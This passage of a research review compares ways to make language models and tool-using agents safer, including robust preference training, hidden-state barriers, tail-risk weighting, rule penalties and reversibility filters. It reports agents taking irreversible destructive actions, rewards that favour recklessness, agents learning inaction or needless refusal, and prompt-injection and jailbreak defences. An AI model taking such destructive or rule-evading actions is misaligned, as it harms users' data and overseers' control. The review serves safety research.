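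The training method has two practical versions. One adds a penalty for sensitivity, so that a small change to a training example doesn't change its loss much. The other weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ means more caution. If two examples have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the second counts about 1.5 times as much as the first with τ = 1, and about 55 times as much with τ = 0.1. The weighting helps if high losses come from minority preferences, but it would also give extra weight to mistaken labels.

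In one experiment, the training preferences mostly favoured text expressing fear, and the test preferences shifted gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences but got much worse as they moved away, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another experiment, the weighted version raised an 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but lowered its score on a multistep reasoning test from 0.44 to 0.36 or less.

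The experiments do not measure how often the models give rare harmful answers, and the weighted version cannot weight a harmful answer that is not in any pair. Robustness may also require more data. For a simple family of models, the proven limit on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, compared with the square root for ordinary DPO. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

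### Barriers in hidden states

Some researchers leave the trained model unchanged and correct its hidden states while it writes. These methods are runtime filters, but they use a learned margin to decide what to change. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a set of linear limits that together enclose the safe states. Their method, SaP, checks the model's hidden state before the model chooses each word. If the state breaks a limit, SaP runs a short optimisation to look for a nearby state that satisfies all of them, and the model continues from there.

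The experiments tested SaP against nine attack methods, after it had been trained on the three that worked best against each model. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with SaP | MMLU accuracy, without → with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
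| Ministral-8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

These reductions are large, but an incoherent answer counts as a successful defence. Chen and colleagues report that SaP could make the model's answers incoherent under many attacks, especially with Ministral-8B. MMLU scores do not reflect this problem, because the benchmark's ordinary questions are unlikely to trigger the filter.

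The researchers also compared SaP with a standard neural classifier. On Llama2-7B, the classifier identified unsafe states more accurately than SaP (97.3% correct, compared with 91.2%), but it was a worse defence when they used it to correct the states. An accurate detector may therefore not provide a good margin, because a correction requires the right direction and distance, while a detector only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary.

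*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method that allows curved boundaries and uses the barrier condition to calculate the correction. The method treats the change in the hidden state from one word to the next as a velocity. When the barrier function b is negative, it finds the smallest change to the velocity that makes b rise at a rate of at least c times its distance below zero. A larger c gives a stronger correction and moves the text further from what the model would otherwise have written.

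Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, with b(h) = h and c = 0.5. If h goes from 1 to −2, the barrier has to rise by at least 1, so the method replaces −2 with 1 + 1 = 2, which is safe. If h goes from −3 to −2, it already rises by 1. The method makes no change because the condition only requires a state outside the safe set to move towards it, so the state remains unsafe for now.

When there are several barriers, BarrierSteer combines them into one function that is always lower than the smallest of them, so it can intervene even when no barrier is negative. For example, at a smoothing setting of 1, two barriers with values of 0.5 combine to −0.19. A formula then gives the correction directly, which makes steering 58 to 79 times faster than with SaP. Tran and colleagues report far fewer successful attacks across four model families and ten kinds of attack, with little effect on tests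 of knowledge and mathematics.

They do not claim a worst-case guarantee. Their theory assumes that the learned barriers capture the intended idea of safety, and a finite set of labelled answers cannot establish that for every state the model might reach. The labels are also coarse, because each hidden state gets the label of the whole answer, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer counts as unsafe. Lipton and colleagues had the same difficulty in choosing a fear radius.

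Even a perfect barrier on hidden states would not guarantee safe text. The method corrects a vector partway through the network. Later layers then turn that vector into probabilities for the next word, and the model usually picks a word at random according to them. The barrier condition limits the vector, but it does not directly limit which word is picked or what a reader could do with the finished answer. The theory also assumes that the state changes smoothly over each step, but a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

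### Judging the scorer

A scorer used as the training objective is a weak test of the trained model, as is any other check used in training. The most informative results in this group therefore come from a different kind of measurement, such as the word list in Zhao and colleagues' small experiment or the human comparisons in Pandit and colleagues' study.

Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma, judge the answers from their adjustable model and its competitors. Gemma ranked the methods in much the same order as the original scorers, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from exploiting those scorers. However, Gemma and the original scorers may miss the same flaws, and Liu and colleagues recommend adding human evaluation.

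Another possibility is to train a policy against a range of objectives, so that it cannot rely on the errors of any one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such training converges under certain assumptions. But in their language-model experiment, they vary only the weight of harm relative to helpfulness, and report only the training objective. They do not test whether the answers also score well with a different scorer.

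Pandit and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how large a scorer's errors can be. Their cost model passed 898 of 1,000 answers from the model trained against it, and human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6.2%) unsafe. It also passed 786 answers from the Safe RLHF model, which was trained against a different scorer, and the experts judged 72 of those (9.2%) unsafe. Training against the cost model therefore did not produce an obviously large number of harmful answers that the cost model missed. This is only weak reassurance, because a safer model would also produce fewer harmful answers for it to miss.

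The cost model's errors are too large for people to use it to confirm a failure rate of 1%, let alone one in a million. It also scores only text, not what an agent does with its tools. People could check a random sample of the answers that the cost model passes, but they would have to read millions of them to confirm a rate as low as one in a million.

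## Experiments on language agents that use tools

When an agent deletes a database table, a program can confirm that the table is gone. Researchers can therefore often measure the harm an agent does with tools without using a second network to judge it. It is harder for the agent to recognize the danger before acting, because the request may be harmless and the danger may lie in something the agent has not looked at. The agent clearing old files faces this problem, and several of these experiments give agents similar tasks.

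### GRPO and the size of the penalty

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is the attempt's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the group teaches the agent nothing.

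Dividing by s keeps updates similar in size across tasks. It also cancels most of the effect of a larger penalty, because a larger penalty increases s too. Dong and colleagues prove that when one attempt in a group of G causes harm, its advantage approaches −√(G − 1) as the penalty grows. They use groups of 32, for which the limit is −5.57.

Suppose 16 of 32 attempts take the fast route, which gets a reward of 10 when nothing goes wrong, and the other 16 take the checked route, which gets a reward of 7. The table shows the advantage of each kind of attempt.

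| Attempt | No catastrophe in the group | One catastrophe, reward −100 | One catastrophe, reward −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, successful | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Checked | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Catastrophe | None | −5.55 | −5.57 |

A group of attempts without a catastrophe pushes the agent away from checking with a total strength of 16, while a group with one pushes it toward checking with a strength of only 1.6, or 2.7 if the penalty for a catastrophe is ten times as large. Even with an unlimited penalty, about 85% of groups would need to contain a catastrophe for these opposing pushes to balance. With 16 fast attempts per group and a 2% failure rate, only 28% of groups do.

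GRPO therefore learns the fast route even when a catastrophe carries a penalty of 1,000, although the fast route's mean reward is then −10.2. Dong and colleagues attribute GRPO's recklessness mostly to its reliance on mean reward, but in this case checking has a much higher mean reward and standardisation hides the difference. They tested penalties four and eight times as large on their own tasks, and the agents still caused harm in 94–99% of hazardous episodes. They did not test a larger penalty without standardisation, which would show how much the mean and standardisation each contribute to the problem.

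### Weighting the worst attempts

TAP, the method of Dong and colleagues, keeps the standardised rewards z_i and applies entropic risk's exponential weighting to them:

w_i = exp(−2z_i) / sum over j of exp(−2z_j), and A_i = 1 − G·w_i.

In the group with one catastrophe, the catastrophic attempt now gets almost all the weight and an advantage of about −31, while every other attempt gets about +1. Together, the 16 checked attempts push the agent towards checking with a strength of 16, compared with 1.6 under GRPO.

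Standardising the rewards before weighting them exponentially keeps the method risk-averse throughout training. As training proceeds, attempts at the same task become more alike and their rewards move closer together. Without standardisation, the exponential weights then become nearly equal, and the method reverts to training on the mean. When the researchers removed standardisation, the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm rose from 66.5% to 71.9% for one model, from 81.6% to 90.8% for another and from 56.9% to 99.6% for the third.

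But the standardisation also makes TAP treat the small loss from a check as a catastrophe whenever the group contains no real one. The checked attempts are then the worst in the group, and they push against checking with a strength of 15.4. In the example, TAP therefore learns to check only if about half the groups contain a catastrophe, which requires a failure rate of about 4%. At the assumed 2%, it would learn the fast route too.

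This problem is worse for an agent that seldom checks. If the agent checks in only one of 32 attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about −31 when nothing goes wrong and only about +1 when there is a catastrophe. TAP therefore probably needs fairly common hazards and an agent that already checks some of the time.

The experiments met both conditions. Hazards occurred in 12% of episodes on one benchmark. On another, the researchers sampled hazards 40% of the time in training and reweighted the results to match a 10% rate. There, they also kept only the kinds of task in which the untrained model already took the careful path at least 5% of the time when there was no hazard. They first trained two of the three models on example runs, 38% of which included a check or a request for permission.

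### Benign tasks with a hidden hazard

Dong and colleagues built the first benchmark, SafeTask, with 1,295 office and server jobs, and held out 377 of them for testing. In one job, the agent has to retire three old pricing tables, which it can drop with a single call. But in one episode out of ten, the tables contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else, and dropping them destroys those prices permanently. The request is worded the same in every episode, but the agent could discover the problem by using one of its tools.

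The second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, consists of pairs of tasks that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file. Here is the share of hazardous episodes in which each agent caused harm.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Before training, told to check | GRPO | GRPO with a multiplier | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 80.0% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
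| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9% | 70.5% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 35.5% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 37.6% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6% | 51.4% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

GRPO made every agent more harmful, and adding a cost budget with a multiplier rarely helped much. TAP made every agent less harmful, though OLMo improved by only three points on SafeTask. Telling the untrained OLMo to check its actions worked slightly better than TAP.

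The 0% figure is the most striking and has the least evidence behind it. It comes from a single training run and 256 hazardous episodes, which covered only four kinds of situation, all of which the agent had trained on with different details. On SafeTask, which has ten kinds of hazard, agents with TAP still caused harm in 57–82% of hazardous episodes. Over 16 runs of the same job at its normal hazard rate, the chance of at least one harmful run was between 54% and 78%.

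TAP's agents became safer without refusing to work. They completed 94–99% of SafeTask jobs when there was no hazard, within about five percentage points of GRPO. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B asked for permission first in almost every episode and still finished 95% of the safe ones. The reward encourages agents to finish tasks, because an agent that does nothing also earns a low reward and so falls into the tail. However, on a separate test of tool use, Gemma became worse at recognising when none of the available tools applied, doing so in 37.5% of cases, down from 50.8%.

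GRPO's bad results are less surprising given that the tasks were designed so that carelessness earns more reward on average. The researchers kept a SafeTask job only if acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe path. A typical catastrophe scored −0.70, on a scale where finishing the job is worth 1 before deductions. On CAPE-Bench, they set the penalty for checking so that the shortcut came out 0.10 ahead. GRPO found the behaviour that these rewards favour. The results show what happens when caution lowers the average reward, but not how often real training rewards have that property.

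The instructions also discouraged caution. In both training and testing on SafeTask, requests to Qwen3 and Gemma ended with a sentence that described the job as routine and asked for as few tool calls as possible. Some real users write this way, but the sentence may account for part of the 79–92% harm rate before training.

Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, a retail customer-service benchmark, in which the customer may change their mind just before the agent makes a change. When the customer did, the agent went ahead anyway in 51% of episodes before training, 55% with GRPO and 3% with TAP. Completion rates were low, at 16% before training, 14% with GRPO and 20% with TAP.

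Tail weighting can also sacrifice much of the expected return for safety. In a small test using real financial returns, with a choice of shares, Treasury bills or cash, the GRPO agent chose shares almost every time and the TAP agent chose Treasury bills. The expected yearly return was 12.2% for GRPO and 3.3% for TAP. Many investors would consider TAP's choice far too cautious. The right amount of caution depends on what the user can afford to lose, but the researchers used the same setting for every task.

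### Penalties on checkable actions

Training can penalise a dangerous action directly, without waiting for a catastrophe. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that a program can often detect a bad action, such as a command that erases a whole directory, even when it can't determine whether the agent is making progress. They penalise the words that make up the bad action and give credit for actions that satisfy a rule, such as reading a file before changing it. They also keep the ordinary reward for finishing the task.

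The penalties and credits are standardised separately from the task reward, so neither dominates the other. They also provide a training signal for GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, since some of those attempts may have erased files and others not.

Li and Shi tested this with Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where the agent runs real commands in an isolated copy of a computer. Over five training runs, the agent averaged 3.71 violations per episode with the task reward alone and 0.66 with the penalties added. The penalties did not make it passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode with them and 4 without. Task success was 9.7% with the penalties and 12.2% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

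The success rate was too low for the experiment to show whether a capable agent would have to give up useful work to avoid the penalties. The same kind of rule defined the penalty and counted the violations, so an agent could lower the count by destroying files with a command the rules don't cover, and the test would not detect it. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users, so the company has an interest in the result.

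The method worked reliably only with all its parts. In a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, Li and Shi penalised failed proof steps and gave no reward for success. The success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, because the model could most surely avoid failed steps by not attempting any, which they call the inaction trap. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run in three.

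Badly chosen rules caused the same problem in airline customer service. One general rule required the agent to confirm before making certain tool calls, and the agent learned not to make those calls. Rules taken from the airline's actual policy prevented this, but none did better on average than the task reward alone. The rules specified which changes to a booking were forbidden, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

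Another failure, unrelated to penalties, occurred in a task where an agent had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the write silently failed. The untrained model never read the list, even when its instructions included the rule, so training could not reward it for doing so. The agent learned the procedure from one demonstration. TAP would have the same difficulty with a check that the agent never tries.

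Developers who can't write rules might ask a language model to judge an agent's actions. Li and Shi tried this with the same model as both agent and judge. On tasks where they also had exact rules, the judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of its reports were false, but it failed as a training signal. Agents trained with the judge committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success for agents trained with the rules. Success varied greatly between the three runs, however.

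In airline service, the judge was much better than the rules at predicting failures that broke no rule. It scored 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the rules, on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. When the researchers trained an agent on the judge's verdicts, the agent's reward fell to zero. The judge was therefore useful as a check after training but not as a training objective. Similarly, the classifier in Chen and colleagues' text experiments detected unsafe states well but corrected them badly.

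### A guardrail trained on a true margin

Pandya and colleagues used a car simulator that gives the exact distance to the nearest obstacle, which is better than relying on a judge. They used the discounted safety equation to train ReGuard, a guardrail based on a language model with 1 billion parameters. ReGuard reads a text description of the scene, estimates whether a proposed action still leaves a way to stay safe, and supplies another action if it doesn't.

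The researchers had to make some changes to apply that equation to a language model. The model produces an answer one token at a time, but the car moves only once the answer is complete, so they applied the discount only then. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would shift the estimated safety values. The guardrail depends on whether a value is above or below zero, so even a small shift could make a doomed state look safe. In place of the penalty, they limited the guardrail to tokens that the original model considered likely. This limit did not quite keep longer text coherent, so when the guardrail had to write whole sentences, they also mixed in the original model's token preferences after training.

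In the first driving test, each guardrail steered the car for the whole run.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same 1B model, trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard failed less than a third as often as GPT-5, a far larger model. However, ReGuard had trained for 66 hours on this track, while GPT-5 had no training on it and almost no time to reason. The comparison mainly shows that GPT-5's general ability did not make up for its lack of training with the right signal.

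The third row gives a fairer comparison, because the model was the same size. It was trained on another language model's predictions of whether each action would keep the car safe, and those predictions were often wrong. When Pandya and colleagues replaced them with correct answers from the first network in the table, the failure rate fell to 16.2%, slightly below ReGuard's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from an accurate signal about consequences, and learning directly from the margin is one way to get it.

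ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery driving could not save the car. A filter with that fault intervenes too late, because it lets the agent continue past the point where the filter can still save the car.

When ReGuard acted as a runtime filter for other language models, it raised the share of runs that reached the goal more than any other text-based guardrail did. A simpler guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger had fewer failures, so it would have ranked above ReGuard on failures alone. But stopping the simulation isn't an option on a road, and that guardrail did not help the agents reach the goal more often.

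In the shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight starting carts under the $50 budget. GPT-4o also kept seven under budget, without any training for the task, and the model ReGuard was built from kept five. A difference of two carts could easily be chance. Ordinary software could solve this task by adding up the prices and removing the most expensive items.

Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard give spoken-style advice to another language model that played the driver. The advice lowered the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% for one that responded only to urgent warnings. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the experiment tested how well it could persuade a driver but not whether it could choose the correct steering itself.

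### Does safety survive further training?

Developers usually go on to make an agent more useful after safety training, which could undo its effects. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most requests are legitimate but leave out some information. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, a model made up a dose and entered it, but afterwards it asked what the dose should be.

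Plaut used direct preference optimisation to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. To keep a model from merely learning one scorer's habits, Plaut used two scorers, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-32B, and scored each trained model with the one that had not supplied its training data. The results below are averages of the published scores over the four models and both scorers, at the stronger of two training settings.

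| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training alone produced a safety score 0.92 higher than helpfulness training alone. After a second round of training for helpfulness, the gap was still 0.77, about 84% of its original size. Plaut reports that when safety training came second, an average of only 11% of the gain from earlier helpfulness training remained across the four models.

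Plaut does not rule out that the helpfulness training didn't work, and the table gives some reason to think it didn't. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness unchanged. The models may have had little room to improve at first, but they had plenty after safety training lowered their helpfulness by 0.74 points, and a round of helpfulness training then recovered only 0.14 of those points. A stronger method that did make the agents more helpful might undo the safety gains.

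Across all the trained models, helpfulness tended to fall as safety rose. The changes fell close to a single straight line, and changes in one explained 77% of the variation in the other. Training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line. An agent can score well on both by gathering information before it acts, as GPT-5.1 did on the same tasks. The smaller models did not learn to do this, possibly because Plaut had far fewer training pairs for the combined goal.

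Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied the same problem in agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They took ordinary tasks and added hazards such as deceptive pop-ups, fake websites and malicious instructions hidden in documents, but left a safe way to finish each task. A program checked for the hazard after every step, so it could detect mistakes that an agent undid before the end.

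The model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, first imitated three kinds of example: ordinary work, tasks completed safely around a hazard, and refusals of harmful requests. Further training used a version of GRPO that rewarded only task completion. Success on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, rose from 49.7% to 54.2%. On a separate safety benchmark, OS-BLIND, the share of attacks that the agent avoided fell only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%.

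This result seems to be the opposite of what Dong and colleagues found, largely because the tasks differed. Dong and colleagues trained on tasks where ignoring a hidden hazard earned more reward on average. Kang and colleagues used ordinary tasks without the added hazards for the second stage, so the agent had no such incentive to unlearn its caution. The two results suggest that training for performance makes agents less safe mainly when it rewards taking risks.

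OS-BLIND also gives credit whenever the harmful result does not occur, whether the agent worked around the danger, refused or got stuck. The refusal examples accounted for most of the improvement in avoidance. The examples of continuing safely preserved more task success at a similar level of avoidance. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded.

### A tail-risk budget at run time

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a risk measure while the agent works, without changing its training. Their runtime filter, TAS, gives each step a risk score based on a language model's assessment and on rules covering the tool, its inputs, any private data and whether the action reaches an outside address. Each step uses part of a single risk budget for the whole task.

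Before a step, TAS samples several possible outputs from the agent and assigns each a cost. It then compares a spectral risk measure, which gives the highest costs the most weight, with the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and earlier steps have used 6. Five sampled versions of an email have costs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. Their average of 2.4 is within the remaining 4, but a risk measure that counted only the worst fifth would be 8, so TAS would reject the step.

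In TAS, a risky step uses up some of the shared budget even if nothing bad happens, which leaves less for the next one. This addresses the problem in Könighofer and colleagues' example, where a filter allowed a 10% risk four times in a row.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. With Llama3-70B, attacks in the user's request succeeded 87.8% of the time without a defence, 71.3% with the best of the simpler defences and 43.5% with TAS. For attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, the figures were 45.5%, 34.5% and 14.0%. When there was no attack, the agent scored 58.3% with TAS and 55.5% without it, so TAS did not block much legitimate work. The gain over simpler defences was smaller with Qwen2-72B, where hidden attacks succeeded 17.1% of the time with TAS and 17.5% with a simple defence.

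The samples show what the agent might do and the scores estimate how risky that looks, but neither shows what the action will actually do. In the pricing-table task, the command to drop the tables is identical whether or not they contain the only copy of some prices. Unless the agent had already checked, TAS would have to reject the command every time or accept it every time, because a tail measure can't find a bad outcome if every sample gets the same score.

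### Who defined the hazard and who measured it

These studies used different tasks, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The methods can still be compared by how much someone had to know in advance and by whether the agent kept working.

| Study | Source of the hazard | Measure of failure | Model size (parameters) | Did the agent do less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Tasks written by a language model, and two adapted benchmarks | Program that checks the simulated result | 4–8 billion | Mostly no |
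| Li and Shi | Rules written by people | Same kind of rules as in training | 4 billion in the main test | No, but it rarely succeeded |
| Pandya and colleagues | Distance or price formula | Simulator | 1 billion | No |
| Plaut | List of risks for each task | Language model not used to score the training data | 7–14 billion | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Five kinds of added hazard, and refusals | Separate benchmark | 9 billion | Partly, through refusals |
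| Pan and colleagues | Attack benchmarks | Success rate of the attacks | 70–72 billion | Little change |

The simulator and the program that checked SafeTask give the firmest measurements, because they record what happened. Both relied on a definition of harm written in advance, so the clearest evidence comes from the studies with the most clearly defined hazards. Plaut's study is closer to open-ended work because its requests leave out important details, but a language model rated the safety of the responses and the tools weren't real.

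The models that learned to be safer were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The one TAS experiment with much larger models did not modify them. A more capable agent might check without special training, as GPT-5.1 apparently did on ToolEmu, but it might also be better at finding actions that a rule misses. These experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

The experiments also leave out the comparison that matters most for choosing between training and checking. Dong and colleagues compared TAP with other training methods and with a cautious prompt, but never put a runtime filter on the GRPO-trained agent. Every SafeTask job includes a tool that reveals the hidden hazard, and the reward function already identifies that tool because it penalizes the agent for using it. A simple filter could block the irreversible step until the agent had called the tool.

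Such a filter could not make the agent act on what it learned from the check. But when untrained agents checked in hazardous episodes, they almost always avoided the harm, so the filter might well bring the harm rate below the 57–82% that remained after TAP. Training would have a clearer advantage where nobody could specify which check the filter should require. Testing this would require tasks whose reward also did not depend on knowing the right check.

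## Transfer tests and incidents in open-ended work

Outside benchmarks, agents often get tasks for which nobody knows the right check. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a company's shared drive before an audit. The agent could delete the only signed copy of a contract, move salary records into a folder that more people can open, or rename a spreadsheet that an invoicing program reads every night. Even someone who knows the company well couldn't list every such mistake.

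A margin objective needs such a list of failures, a measure of the distance from each one, a simulator in which the agent can fail safely, and hazards the agent can see. Here, the simulator would have to include the invoicing program, the auditors and everyone who might look for a file next month.

In the experiments on tool-using agents, researchers supplied much of this by hand. They gave ReGuard exact distances, TAP a program that checked the outcome, and RLVP written rules. Training without a distance can still penalise a catastrophe after it happens, as TAP does, but without a simulator the catastrophe has to happen in the real world.

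### Reversibility as a distance

An agent that knows it can undo a deletion may not need to know whether the deletion is a mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The class depends on the details of the action and on the backups and permissions in place, so the same command can fall into different classes. Here is how the definitions apply to one file.

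| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes |
| Move it to another private folder | R1, restorable | The agent can put it back, provided the move overwrote nothing |
| Delete it after saving a copy | R1, restorable | The agent can write the copy back itself |
| Delete a report that a program can regenerate | R2, compensable | A further step gives an acceptable replacement at a known cost |
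| Delete it when only an administrator can restore it | R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person |
| Delete the only copy | R4, irreversible | Nobody can recover the contents |
| Email it to an outsider | R4, irreversible | Deleting the message does not make the reader forget it |

For the agent clearing old files, this suggests a third route, which is to copy the files to an archive before deleting them. If copying reduces the reward by 1 and restoring a needed file reduces it by 5, the mean reward is 10 − 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 8.9. That is better than 7.8 for the fast route and 7 for the checked one, and it loses no data. The agent doesn't have to identify which files somebody needs, because it only has to test that the copy is complete and that it can write the files back.

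The classes resemble a margin in that a run is only as reversible as its least reversible action. The filter Waghmare and Sufi built from the classes also partly accounts for what earlier steps make possible. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but it makes a later email more dangerous. So once an agent has read data, the filter treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

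The scale is a crude measure of distance, though. The gap between R1 and R2 has no size, so the scale cannot be used in a barrier condition, which limits how fast a margin may shrink. The classes also ignore how bad an effect is. Emailing the lunch menu to a caterer is R4, while moving the invoicing spreadsheet is R1, even if a night's invoices fail before anyone moves it back. Waghmare and Sufi do not offer reversibility as a replacement for judging severity or permission.

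They tested the classes only as a filter. In training, a penalty on every R4 action could teach an assistant never to send email, which is the inaction trap that Li and Shi found. Penalising only R4 actions taken without permission would avoid that, but the assistant might then ask permission for everything.

Even the filter would require frequent approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where the filter would have stopped for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The filter would have stopped all 29 actions, while a simpler filter that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped 18. The first filter would have caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have stopped for approval 1,904 times,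 and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a stop. The simpler filter was almost as intrusive.

Undoing an action can also do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time, while merging the two versions kept it. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

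The labels are uncertain too. Sufi reviewed 148 tools using AI suggestions and agreed with the draft class for only 75. In most of the other cases, Sufi moved the tool to a less reversible class. If a label is too lenient, a filter that uses it will occasionally make a mistake, but a policy trained on it could learn to prefer the mislabelled action, just as a policy drifts towards states where a learned barrier function is too high.

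### From refusing in words to refusing in actions

A developer who cannot define a margin for actions might rely on safety training for text, where examples are plentiful, and hope that it carries over to actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They posed each harmful request in a plain chat and again with tools available, such as tools for starting a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. They used twenty fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked a required approval number.

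The last column below is not in the paper, but it follows from the other published figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat predicts safer actions, but how well depends on the model. Llama was half as likely to make an unsafe tool call if it had refused the request in chat. For Qwen the difference was only ten points, so a chat test would have been a poor guide to its actions. Command R looks the safest partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

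The versions with tools also specified which tool to use, so the comparison changes both the channel and the wording. With a safety reminder in the system prompt, the rate of unsafe tool calls on requests the model had refused in chat fell from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Gupta and colleagues then examined the models' activations. Earlier research had linked refusal to one direction in activation space, roughly the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activation predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. Stronger steering prevented nearly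 all the unsafe calls, but it also suppressed harmless tool use or garbled the output.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. None of these examples involved a tool. The researchers then asked each model to use a given web page for a harmful purpose and recorded whether the model fetched the page.

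The training carried over for three models. Harmful fetches fell by 20 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 55 for Hermes-3 and 62 for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Many harmful fetches remained because these models had started out fetching the page for 70–90% of harmful requests.

The other four models became less useful or broke. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful fetches, but its fetches for harmless requests also fell, to 81%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating the same tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one training run per model, so a recipe tuned to each model might do better. Still, a developer could not have predicted these results from the text training alone.

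Before this training, a third of the harmful fetches came with a written refusal in the same turn. Anyone who read only the text would have thought the model had declined. The absence of a fetch is also weak evidence that a model refused. Mistral-7B rarely fetched a page for a harmful request, but in 64.5% of the cases where it made no call, it gave a harmful answer using information already stored in the model.

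Both studies used short exchanges in which the user asked for something harmful. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real work. Its 120 test cases mostly use OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read a user's files, write emails and run code. Each case is a 64-turn conversation about ordinary office work. Around turn 46, the assistant encounters text that an attacker has planted in an instruction file, an email or a web page.

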